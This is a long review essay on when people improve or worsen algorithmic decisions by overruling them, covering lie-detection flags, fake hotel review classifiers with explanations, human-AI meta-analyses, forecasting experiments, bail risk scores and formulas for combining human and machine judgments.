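Anchoring is a simpler explanation than confirmation bias. People who anchor start from the first figure or verdict they see and adjust it too little. Wang and colleagues interpret their own results this way. Anchoring would produce the same estimates on *Golden Balls* even if nobody watched the clip differently. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to record what viewers noticed, for example by asking them to list the signs they used to judge each contestant.

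### Does timing explain the earlier overruling result?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that timing could explain the conflicting results of earlier research on algorithmic advice. They list 13 studies. The advice affected people's decisions in all nine studies that they classify as showing it early, and in none of the four that they classify as showing it late. They say that in one of those four, Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, judges saw the classifier's prediction after reading the statement.

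The pattern is weaker than it looks because the studies measured very different things. For instance, one of the "late" studies found that participants were less willing to use a medical AI than a human provider, but it did not test whether advice changes a judgment already made.

The description of Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment is also doubtful. According to their instructions, the slider, preset to the classifier's score, was below each statement. Many judges may have read from top to bottom and made up their minds before looking at the slider. But the score wasn't hidden until they had finished, as it would have been on a separate screen like the one used for the late group on *Golden Balls*, so the arrangement was closer to showing the statement and the score together.

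In an additional experiment, reported in their working paper's appendix, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 256 people the flags at the same time as the clips. These people put the chance of stealing at 28.7% for contestants flagged as unlikely to steal and 62.4% for those flagged as likely to, almost the same as the early group's estimates in the main experiment. All the flags in this experiment were right, so accuracy on the flagged clips equals agreement with the flags. It averaged 75%, against 55.5% for a control group. If simultaneous flags can be this persuasive, timing is a poor explanation for why judges disregarded a machine's score that was in front of them.

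Even flags shown after the video influenced people more than Kleinberg and Verschuere's scores did. The flags widened the gap in viewers' estimates from 6 points to 16, whereas judges who could overrule the text classifier agreed with it no more often than judges who had never seen its scores. Other evidence also suggests that late advice can be very persuasive. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that people who bought a label in von Schenk and colleagues' study had already seen the statement, yet followed the label closely. However, those buyers had chosen to ask for advice, so they may have been unusually willing to take it.

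Other differences between the experiments could matter more than timing. In the *Golden Balls* experiment, a flag appeared on only one clip in five and gave a "very high" or "very low" chance. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges saw a score for every statement, often one close to the middle. They were also told to adjust the score, which may have suggested that it needed adjusting. Scores near the middle can't be the whole explanation, because the judges lost most of their accuracy on statements with scores further from the middle. Showing the score before, beside or after the text of Kleinberg and Verschuere's statements would show how much timing contributed.

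### When the early warning is wrong

If early flags are more persuasive because people look for evidence that supports them, showing wrong flags early should make them more persuasive too. The published averages for the main *Golden Balls* experiment combine right and wrong flags, but the rough estimate of how often viewers reversed flags indicates how much the wrong ones probably lowered accuracy. If viewers could not tell right flags from wrong ones, they were right about 22% of the time when they saw a wrong flag before the video and about 40% of the time when they saw it afterwards. Unaided viewers would have been right on about 47% of the same clips. Early flags still raised accuracy overall because there were three right flags for every wrong one.

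Research on other tasks supports the assumption that early advice persuades people whether or not it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022), people reading medical images either saw the AI's findings from the start or first recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they accepted fewer of its errors but also less of its correct advice. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, apparently because answering first had made them surer of themselves.

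Several other experiments show how far wrong advice can mislead people, but they don't show how much of the harm is due to timing. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which 79% of participants agreed with an expert system's incorrect opinion on a legal question. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect support from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of criminal defendants. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with an AI's prediction already on display. Their accuracy fell steeply when the prediction was wrong.

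Whether to show a flag early therefore depends on how often it is right. Moving the flags from after the clip to before it raised agreement with them by roughly 18 percentage points. (The early group's head start may make this a slight overestimate.) If viewers can't tell right flags from wrong ones, and *q* is the share of flags that are right, then:

change in accuracy on flagged clips = 0.18 × (2*q* − 1)

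When *q* is 75%, as in the experiment, early flags raise accuracy by nine points. At 50% they have no effect, and below 50% they lower it.

In the press release, Gneezy urges platforms such as YouTube and TikTok to show warnings before people watch a video. This could lower accuracy where lies are less common than on *Golden Balls*. In the test set, 43% of contestants stole, and 64% of those the classifier flagged as stealers did steal. If only 10% of contestants had stolen and the classifier had flagged stealers and splitters at the same rates, only about 21% of its flags would have been right. Showing the flags before the video would then have lowered accuracy on the flagged clips by about ten points, and most of the contestants viewers newly distrusted would have been honest.

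## Detecting fake hotel reviews with machine help

Neither the flags on *Golden Balls* nor the labels in the earlier experiments came with reasons. If people could see why a program chose each label, they might overrule only the labels with bad reasons. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this idea on hotel reviews, which programs can sort into genuine and fake with almost 90% accuracy. People were right 62% of the time when they saw only the program's label and 73% when they also saw the words it was based on. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more labels, including wrong ones.

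### Writers who had never seen the hotel

Most of these experiments use a collection of reviews that began with *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers took 400 five-star reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, a dollar each to write fake ones. Each writer saw a hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review written as if by a customer. A later extension added negative reviews, bringing the total to 1,600, half of them fake.

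Three students who judged 160 of the original reviews were right 53%, 57% and 62% of the time. All three leaned towards "genuine", and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. The best program was right 89.8% of the time, even though the researchers always tested it on hotels that were not in its training data.

That is about 20 points better than Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier did on people's plans. The words that separated the two kinds of review suggest why. Genuine reviews used more words like "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location", whereas fake ones mentioned "Chicago", "husband", "vacation" and "luxury". Guests remember the room, but someone who has never been there has to write about the city and the company. Kleinberg and Verschuere argue that the programs may be detecting ignorance of the hotel rather than deception. (The liars in their own study also wrote about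 something outside their experience, but the honest writers there were describing events that hadn't happened yet, so they had less concrete detail to offer.)

The narrow subject also helps accuracy. When Ott and colleagues gave their program only counts of word categories, the kind of information that Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier used, it was 76.8% accurate. It got close to 90% only when it used individual words and pairs of words. Many of those words would be useless for reviews on another topic, or even of hotels in another city. Mukherjee and colleagues reached only 68% when they tried the same approach on Yelp reviews.

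No program that reads only the text can detect every fake review. Lai and Tan point out that someone could copy a genuine review and post it as their own.

### From highlighted words to a stated accuracy

Lai and Tan's program gave each word a fixed weight for or against "deceptive" and added up the weights. They trained it on 80% of the 1,600 reviews, and it classified 87% of the other 320 correctly. After three practice reviews, people recruited through Mechanical Turk each judged 20 of those 320 reviews. They earned a dollar, plus two cents for each correct answer. A different group of 80 people received each form of help.

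| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and the statement that the program is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Program alone | 87.0% |

The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights, shaded darker or lighter blue by importance, but did not show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Without the label, highlights raised accuracy only slightly above 51%, and the similar reviews did not raise it significantly.

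Even the small gain from highlights alone may have come from the practice reviews. One of these was a fake with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant reported looking for other reviews full of "my" and "I". Fake reviews in this collection do tend to use these words more, but people probably would not have guessed that from the blue highlights alone.

Every group that saw the program's label was more accurate than people without help but less accurate than the program. Showing the label alone closed less than a third of the gap between unaided people and the program, while showing it with a stated accuracy closed about two thirds.

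### Did people find the wrong labels?

People who saw the program's label and the highlighted words followed the label 78.7% of the time. Their accuracy and the program's imply that they followed about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They reversed 21% of all labels, and only about 16% of those reversals were correct, compared with the 13% expected from random reversals. They reversed wrong labels about 1.3 times as often as correct ones, but would have had to do so nearly seven times as often to match the program's accuracy.

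Somebody who followed a random 78.7% of the labels would have been right about 71% of the time. The group was right 72.5% of the time, so skill at spotting errors could account for roughly one percentage point of its accuracy.

Highlights also made people accept more wrong labels. With highlights, people followed 74% of the wrong labels, while the group that saw only the label followed at most 66%. If that group had followed more, its accuracy would have been higher than 61.9%, because people in all five groups that saw labels followed right labels at least slightly more often than wrong ones.

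Lai and Tan showed another group highlights on randomly chosen words. These people followed 73.4% of the labels, so meaningless highlights produced more than half of the rise in agreement. Lai and Tan infer from the remaining difference that people found something useful in the real highlights. They may have, but there is no sign that it helped them tell right labels from wrong ones. People followed right labels significantly more often than wrong ones when the highlights were random, but not when they were real.

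Telling people the program's accuracy may work somewhat better than showing them highlights. Lai and Tan found that the two groups agreed with the label about equally often, but the group told the accuracy was right two percentage points more often. Slightly more of its reversals must therefore have been right (about 21%, if agreement was the same). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the same data and also finds that people who knew the program's accuracy were better at telling when to rely on it. This is a little surprising, since a figure that is the same for every review can't show which labels are wrong. Knowing it may have led people to accept the label unless they had a strong reason not to.

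But people did not pay close attention to the figure itself. Lai and Tan told other groups that the program was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its labels were unchanged. These groups agreed with the labels only slightly less often, and people told that the program was 50% accurate still did significantly better than people told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect. A percentage may therefore work partly as the random highlights did, by making the label look more authoritative.

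Overconfidence probably does not explain the reversals in this experiment. About 40% of the participants underestimated how many reviews they had judged correctly, and only 18% overestimated.

### Teaching people the program's patterns

Highlights might be more useful to people who have learned what the highlighted words suggest about a review. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested short tutorials in three experiments with 480 people each. Some participants read rules, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones more detail about the layout of rooms. Others practised on ten reviews and saw the right answer, the program's label and the important words after each. Some did both.

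People who had only a tutorial to help them classified about 60% of reviews correctly, compared with 86.3% for the program. All five tutorials gave better results than no training, but the difference was significant for only two. Still, 74% of participants called their tutorial useful, as did about 90% of those whose tutorial combined rules and examples.

The program had classified all ten examples correctly, so participants never saw it make a mistake. They could learn its patterns but had little chance to learn where those patterns fail, which matters when deciding whether to override it.

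In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial and most people also had help while judging. Highlights in a single colour made no significant difference. When the program marked words typical of fake reviews in red and words typical of genuine ones in green, accuracy rose above 70%, and adding the program's label brought no significant further gain. Lai and colleagues prefer coloured words to labels because people keep more control over the decision. However, a review full of dark red words makes it fairly obvious how the program classified it, so people may have been following the program's classification even when no label was shown.

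The researchers are also encouraged by how many people beat the program on their own 20 reviews. Only 2 of 480 did so in the first experiment, but 26 of 320, or 8%, did when they had coloured highlights. Much of this could be luck. A person who reversed one in ten of the program's labels at random would beat it on 20 reviews about 5% of the time, because one or two lucky reversals are enough. People who agree with the program more often have a better chance of narrowly beating it, even if they cannot tell which of its labels are wrong.

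More accurate programs do not necessarily give more useful explanations. In the third experiment, BERT, the language model that von Schenk and colleagues also used, classified 90.9% of the reviews correctly, but people did better with highlights from the simpler program, perhaps because its important words varied less between reviews. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) also reports that people detected fake reviews better after a tutorial and with explanations on display. Both this result and the one with coloured words show that people can learn from a program, which is different from correcting it.

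In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had practised on examples were confused about why the program associated certain words with fake reviews. One complained that they couldn't "find a rhyme or reason" for them. "Chicago", for example, is associated with fake reviews because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, whereas guests name particular places. Someone who knows this could see that the word means something else in a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest explaining why a word matters as well as marking it.

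Current language models can write such a reason in a sentence, but they can also write a plausible reason for a wrong label. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used hotel reviews in an experiment partly because no explanation provides verifiable proof of the right answer. If readers can't check a reason, fluent prose could have the same effect as random highlights, or just make them more confident, as explanations did in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests short written explanations with 240 people who judge whether used cars are overpriced. Explanations may help more in that task, since a buyer can presumably check some of the reasons against the car's details.

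The programs and the idea of a fake review used in these experiments date from 2011 to 2020. People can now have a language model write fake reviews, and advice to treat superlatives and mentions of husbands as signs of a fake may not apply to those reviews at all.

### Warning people where the program fails

A developer can tell people which kinds of review the program gets wrong instead of explaining each label. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with an invented program. Participants read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on 22 (73%) of the 30 reviews that each person judged: 19 of 20 ordinary ones, two of five with fewer than 50 words, and one of five with more than three exclamation marks. One group judged the reviews without the program's help, a second saw its labels, and a third saw the labels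 and a warning beside each short or exclamatory review, for example that the program was 20% accurate for that type.

This experiment is the source of a frequently quoted example in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of human-machine pairs in many fields. The meta-analysis reports accuracy of 73% for the machine, 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The 69% seems to describe the group with warnings, which did 14 points better than people alone. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant overall gain from the labels by themselves.

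The warnings improved people's overall accuracy, but not in the way the researchers expected. People followed the program more on the 20 reviews without a warning, where it was nearly always right, and were no more accurate on the reviews that carried one. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the program seemed more reliable once people knew that its errors fell into a few types. They think that people knew the labels on the reviews with warnings were doubtful, but not whether to reverse them.

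Yet because there were only two possible labels, participants could have used the warnings to choose an answer. If a program is right 20% of the time, the opposite label is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed all ten labels with a warning would have been right on seven of them. If they also accepted all the other labels, they would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%, without any ability to recognise a fake. That is 13 points above the program's accuracy, while the participants' actual accuracy was about four points below it.

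About 67 people took part in this task after exclusions, so the estimates are rough. The group with warnings also improved by about 0.6 points per review and might have done better with more practice. But the result suggests that people need an instruction ("reverse these labels") as well as the error rate. If so, the developer could build that rule into the program instead.

### Overruling two programs at once

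Human overrides were much better in a 2019 experiment that Kleinberg and Verschuere discuss. The judges saw labels from two programs, along with word-category counts for each review and the averages for all reviews of the same hotel. Their final labels were right 95.1% of the time, against 94.9% for the better program, a difference of three reviews in 3,000.

Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect a ceiling effect, meaning the program was already so accurate that people had little room to improve on it. Only 300 of the 3,000 reviews were fake, so calling every review genuine would have been right 90% of the time, which makes the figures look even less impressive.

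However, some of the overrides behind the overall figure were unusually good. When the judges reversed a label that both programs had given, they were right 55 times and wrong 17 times (76% right). They lost almost all of this gain when the programs disagreed, because they then sided with the worse program 64% of the time. If they had followed the better one in every disagreement, they would have made about 113 errors instead of 148. So there was room for improvement, and the ceiling can't be the main reason the total barely changed. It also doesn't explain Lai and Tan's result, since their participants finished at least 12 points below the program.

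The good reversals may be partly due to how the researcher made the fakes. Three people wrote all 300 of them, and each judge read 25 reviews of a single hotel in one sitting. A judge could notice that two suspicious reviews sounded alike, whereas the programs classified each review separately. Such similarities could also be useful evidence outside the study when one person writes many fake reviews. The final labels combined the votes of three judges, which may also have helped.

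No group saw the labels without the word counts, so we don't know whether the counts contributed. The hotel-review experiments therefore give no good evidence that explanations make overrides more accurate. In Lai and Tan's data, where the effect is easiest to measure, explanations made overrides rarer, which raised accuracy because the program was right 87% of the time.

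## Overriding algorithms in other kinds of decision

In other fields too, people who can overrule a more accurate machine usually do worse than it would alone. The exceptions are mostly people who were better than the machine to begin with, or who made good use of facts it did not have. Lie detection could be an unusually bad task for human overrides, since people tend to believe what they hear and seldom have anything to check it against.

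### More than a hundred experiments

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only papers that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, many of which tested several designs or outcomes, giving 370 comparisons in total.

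Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g* to put outcomes ranging from accuracy to writing quality on one scale. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. If accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points and a *g* of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points.

| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
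|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Most of the lie-detection experiments fit the first and last rows, although Kleinberg and Verschuere's free-overruling group hardly fits the first.

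The sizes of the effects are harder to compare than their directions. A ten-percentage-point difference in accuracy gives a *g* of about 0.2 if each person judges one statement, but about 0.9 if each judges 20, because scores based on more statements vary less by chance.

The split in the last two rows follows partly from arithmetic. With two possible labels, a person and a machine disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Therefore:

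person's accuracy − machine's accuracy = share of cases where only the person is right − share where only the machine is right

A person who is less accurate than the machine overall must be wrong in most of their disagreements with it. To do better than the machine, they have to identify the minority of disagreements in which they are right, but in lie detection people's confidence is almost unrelated to their accuracy. Most of the classifiers in these experiments were more accurate than unaided people, so based on the meta-analysis, we would expect human correction to reduce accuracy.

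Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%. Some of these people may also have seen warnings about the pictures the AI tended to get wrong. An equally accurate AI did not produce such a gain with fake hotel reviews, which people judge poorly. By the same reasoning, an investigator who can check facts might benefit from a text classifier's advice.

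The averages cover tasks as different as medical diagnosis and writing, and nearly 98% of the variation in the comparisons with the better of humans or AI alone reflects something other than sampling error. Losses were concentrated in tasks with a fixed set of options, which made up about 85% of the comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs for the loss. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

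In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most of the lie-detection experiments. But the meta-analysis compares only final performance, so it doesn't show how many outputs people reversed or how many of those reversals were correct. It also has very little evidence on designs in which people step in only on selected cases.

Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the loss was confined to an earlier period. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier meta-analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g*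 = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI's performance alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer of them. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Because they also excluded simple classifiers, the update covers few programs like Kleinberg and Verschuere's. It still shows that better technology has not been enough to make people and machines together outperform the better of the two alone.

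### Forecasting students' test scores

One argument for letting people overrule a machine is that they may otherwise refuse to use it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 participants in Switzerland, about half of them students at ETH Zurich. Each participant forecast the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students in a national mathematics test, given nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college. Participants were paid up to 15 Swiss francs based on the accuracy of one randomly chosen forecast.

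Before every fifth student, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. The 108 people in the delegation group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 participants could adjust it as much as they liked.

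People who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66% of the time, compared with about 73% for those who could. Those who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in their forecasts, but their forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. That difference is small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, by about 11 percentiles on average. If an estimate is off by 20, moving it 11 in a random direction leaves the average error unchanged, since the new error is either 9 or 31. But if it is off by 5, the new error is 6 or 16. Random adjustments therefore make estimates less accurate on average when they were already nearly right. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, random adjustments of this size and frequency would have raised the average error by about 1.4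 percentiles. The actual increase was 0.6, so participants probably had some sense of which way to adjust, but not enough to improve accuracy overall.

Participants did not intervene more when the model's estimates were furthest from the truth. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of estimates, compared with 64% of the rest, and their changes to the worst quarter were smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an emergency brake. The task was hard, however, because participants saw only the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. No one with only those facts would have expected a student to do far better than they suggested. Judges in most lie-detection experiments are in the same position.

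Whether greater uptake of the model makes up for the accuracy lost to adjustments depends on what people would otherwise use. In this experiment the alternative was as good as the model, so greater uptake did not improve accuracy. If everyone who turned the model down had used a worse source, allowing adjustments would have reduced the overall error only if that source were off by more than about 24 percentiles, at least six more than the model. This calculation assumes the observed rates of uptake and error.

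Letting people overrule a lie-detection program so that more of them will use it looks like a poor trade. In the experiment with fines for accusations, a label that judges could overrule raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points, while the classifier alone was nearly 20 points more accurate than unaided judges. Average accuracy would rise only if permission to overrule more than doubled the number of people who use the program. Permission may not have that large an effect, since most judges in that experiment declined to buy a label they were free to ignore.

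### Judges and risk scores

Some American courts give judges a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. The estimate usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge may disregard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on these tools and find that judges often override them. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

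*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of overrides. It analyses 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

These rates are close to those in the experiment with fines, where judges reversed 13% of "truthful" labels and 60% of "deceptive" ones. In both settings, people mostly rejected the verdict that would harm someone. The bail judges still paid some attention to the algorithm. If they had ignored it and released the same 83% of defendants, they would have gone against it in about 28% of cases.

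A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk tool improves a judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 cases. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the tool's recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. The judge went against the tool in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about six percentage points and had no significant effect on the share of wrong decisions.

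Judges may also depart from a recommendation for reasons other than accuracy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to newly introduced risk scores but deviated from them in systematic ways, which suggested that they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, defendants' age, employment and marital status predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the scores implied. An earlier version of the study reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

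Fear of blame may matter as well. Albright, who studied bail in Kentucky, argues that a lenient recommendation gives judges "cover", because they are blamed less for a mistaken decision if the algorithm agreed with it. Judges there departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones with the same risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges more compliant but not noticeably more accurate.

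### Why bail overrides are hard to score

Researchers who run a lie-detection experiment know which statements were lies and can score every override. With bail, they learn the outcome only for people whom the judge released. Someone in jail can't skip a court date or commit a burglary, so nobody finds out whether detention was necessary. This is called the selective labels problem. The override rates in Angelova and colleagues' data show how much it hides:

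| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of cases | Outcome known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 74% | Yes |
| Release | Detained | 10% | No |
| Detain | Released | 9% | Yes |
| Detain | Detained | 7% | No |

Slightly more than half of the overrides are decisions to detain, which nobody can check directly because nobody sees how the detained people would have behaved if released. A simple remedy is to assume that they would have behaved like released people with the same risk score. This assumption fails if judges detained them for good reasons that the score left out, such as a threat to a witness.

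Angelova and colleagues instead relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released as many people as a given judge did.

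Comparing the judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency, much as the AUC does for a lie detector. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent offences or weighted offences by their cost to society, so a special concern with serious crime does not explain them.

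Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the judges detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so the judges may have done no worse than random selection.

The Dane County trial seems to contradict this, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, with cash bail required from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. But they compared the tool's unadjusted recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A harsher rule leads to more errors of this kind even if it ranks defendants equally well, just as lowering a lie detector's cut-off leads to more honest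 people being classified as liars.

A harsher rule should also release fewer people who go on to reoffend, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in such releases, which counts somewhat in the judge's favour. They calculate that the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.8 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, their data are inconclusive. The trial is good evidence against always following that particular tool, but it does not establish that the judge was better at predicting who would reoffend.

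### The judges who beat the algorithm

About 10% of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, or only about six people, did better than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. The individual estimates are too imprecise to identify them. To study what set the better judges apart, the researchers used a looser definition of high skill, counting every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some of these judges probably did worse. As a group, however, their decisions led to a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's would have been, while the remaining judges' decisions led to a rate 3.5 points higher.

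The difference largely persisted over time, so luck does not explain it. A judge whose first-half results predicted one extra point of misconduct, relative to the algorithm, had about 0.7 extra points in the second half of the period.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and gave similar weight to the facts it used, but they used other information differently. The judges received a written report with details the algorithm did not use, including the exact charges, the defendant's address and notes from a court officer. They generally decided from this report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so an ability to read faces is unlikely to explain why some judges did better.

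Weaker judges were much more likely than better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which was strongly related to risk. They gave too little weight to warning signs that did matter, such as a charge of violence against an adult. After they heard an unrelated case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

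Inconsistency seems to have worsened the weaker judges' decisions more than bad rules of thumb did. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges' usual way of weighing those facts accounted for only about 0.7 of their 3.5 extra points of misconduct. These judges would have done better by following a model of their own habits than by deciding each case afresh. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar 2018 finding by Jon Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg who studied lie detection) and colleagues that following a model of judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

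Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to order supervision, whereas the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevented some misconduct, judges who ordered it would seem better at predicting who would misbehave. This could not happen in deception detection, because labeling a statement does not change whether it is true.

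Choosing the right reviewers in advance would be difficult. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges did well. Only a background in police work did, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. A court can keep records and compare its judges after a few hundred cases, but an agency that screens travellers for lies could seldom do the same.

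## Combining human and machine judgments without free overruling

An agency that cannot identify good reviewers could change what it asks of them so that they don't have to notice when the machine is wrong. It could combine human and machine judgments by formula, send people only certain cases, ask them for one observation instead of a verdict, or train them with feedback. In medical diagnosis, combining judgments by formula has been more accurate than either the people or the machine alone. There is no good evidence that any of these designs has outperformed both in detecting lies, mainly because unaided judges are so poor at it that even an ideal formula would gain almost nothing from their judgments. The most promising result for lie detection comes from asking people only how detailed a statement is, which made them right 59% to 79% of the time.

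### When two judgments are better than one

Combining human and machine judgments can be more accurate than using either alone only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and if the method can identify which one to trust in those cases. Suppose a classifier is right 69% of the time and a person 54%, with independent errors. At least one of them is right on 86% of statements, so a combination could in principle be much more accurate than either. But the classifier is right in most of their disagreements. If the method uses only the two labels, and each judge is equally reliable whichever label it gives, the best policy is to side with the classifier every time. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that when always following the AI is a good policy, it is unclear why a person should take part at all, except for ethical or legal reasons.

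Scores are more useful than labels because they also show how strong each judgment is. Suppose the classifier's scores average 60 for lies and 50 for truths, and follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 10. With a cut-off of 55, the classifier is right 69% of the time. Averaging each score with one from an equally good person whose errors are independent leaves the averages at 60 and 50 but reduces the standard deviation to about 7, because the person's errors and the classifier's often offset each other. Accuracy rises to 76%.

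If the second person is guessing, their scores average 55 for both lies and truths. Averaging the two sets of scores then halves the gap between lies and truths to 5 points, but the standard deviation shrinks only to 7, so accuracy falls to 64%.

A formula can avoid this harm by giving the weaker member less weight:

| Second member's own accuracy | Averaged equally with the 69% classifier | With the best possible weights |
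|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 69% |
| 54% | 66% | 69% |
| 66% | 74% | 74% |
| 69% | 76% | 76% |

Giving human and machine judgments equal weight improves accuracy only if the person is right more than about 58% of the time. At the usual 54%, the best weights would add about a third of a percentage point, too little to show up after rounding.

The gain also shrinks if the two members make similar errors. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) compared 145 people and five image-recognition programs on distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's scores and a program's, and about 0.7 between two people's or two programs'. In the example above, a correlation of 0.4 would cut the gain for two equally good members from seven points to about three. Steyvers and colleagues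 found that a person paired with a program beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs only when the two were about equally accurate.

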